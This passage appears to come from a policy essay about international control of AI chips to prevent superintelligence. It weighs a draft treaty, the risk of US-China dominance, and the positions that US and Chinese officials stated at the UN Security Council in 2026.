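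Even without a limit on AI, these countries control the supply of chips and can refuse to sell them for any reason. A treaty could strengthen or weaken their position. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let only members own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. It would also oblige members to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-member states. A narrower treaty would require suppliers to sell to any buyer that accepted inspection, whether or not it had joined, so suppliers would give up some of their current discretion.

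The two largest powers might also make the rules for everyone else. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) warns that their new dialogue, which began with strategic stability, could lead to this. If the two governments decide what counts as an "incident" or a "capability threshold", others may have to accept their definitions. India is outside both the dialogue and the twenty-country call for an AI institution, so it has little influence on either.

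The Tribune also argues that this danger is limited, because two governments competing for markets will find it hard to act together, and each needs other countries' support. The supply chain is another check, because the two can't enforce a worldwide limit without the other four governments. This helps those four much more than it helps India or Kenya, which would gain more from guaranteed supply and a seat where governments decide the definitions.

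Leaving out the two great powers would avoid a duopoly, but it would also exclude the countries most likely to violate the limits. A closed list of powers would at least restrict what the two could do together under the treaty. They could enforce the limit on chips but could not decide what universities may study. The fear that a world authority might become a tyranny applies less to a regime like this, because it would have no police, no AI models of its own and no power to give orders.

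### The American objection

The present US government rejects global regulation of AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the Council on 23 September 2026 that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator". He said that American legislators would regulate AI for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

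Kratsios worries that dialogue will drift towards global governance. This is a serious concern, because voters can remove a legislature that regulates badly but have no comparable way to remove an international regulator. The necessity test partly supports him, since by that test no authority needs to overrule governments or own data centres. National legislatures could pass all the export and inspection rules that the six governments would need.

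But the United States can't use a national law to find out what is happening in a Chinese data centre. For that, it would need inspectors in China, and China would expect the same in return. Trump's objection therefore goes further than his adviser's. Asked about working with China on AI, he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to The Irish Times.

This makes sense if the only danger is losing the race, but less sense if a rival's mistake could also harm Americans or if the lead shrinks. The US government also applies the principle of national regulation inconsistently, since it claims authority over some chips made abroad and has pressed its allies to match its export controls. In June, the State Department's Jacob Helberg told a meeting of the Pax Silica countries that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction",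 according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

China sounds more willing. Fu told the Security Council that he wanted a global framework based on consensus soon. Consensus would give China a veto, and The Tribune's article observes that China has taken the high ground on governance without conceding anything on capability. Both countries already restrict some exports, and the incident channel would let them exchange some information, but they have not agreed to let each other's inspectors count chips.
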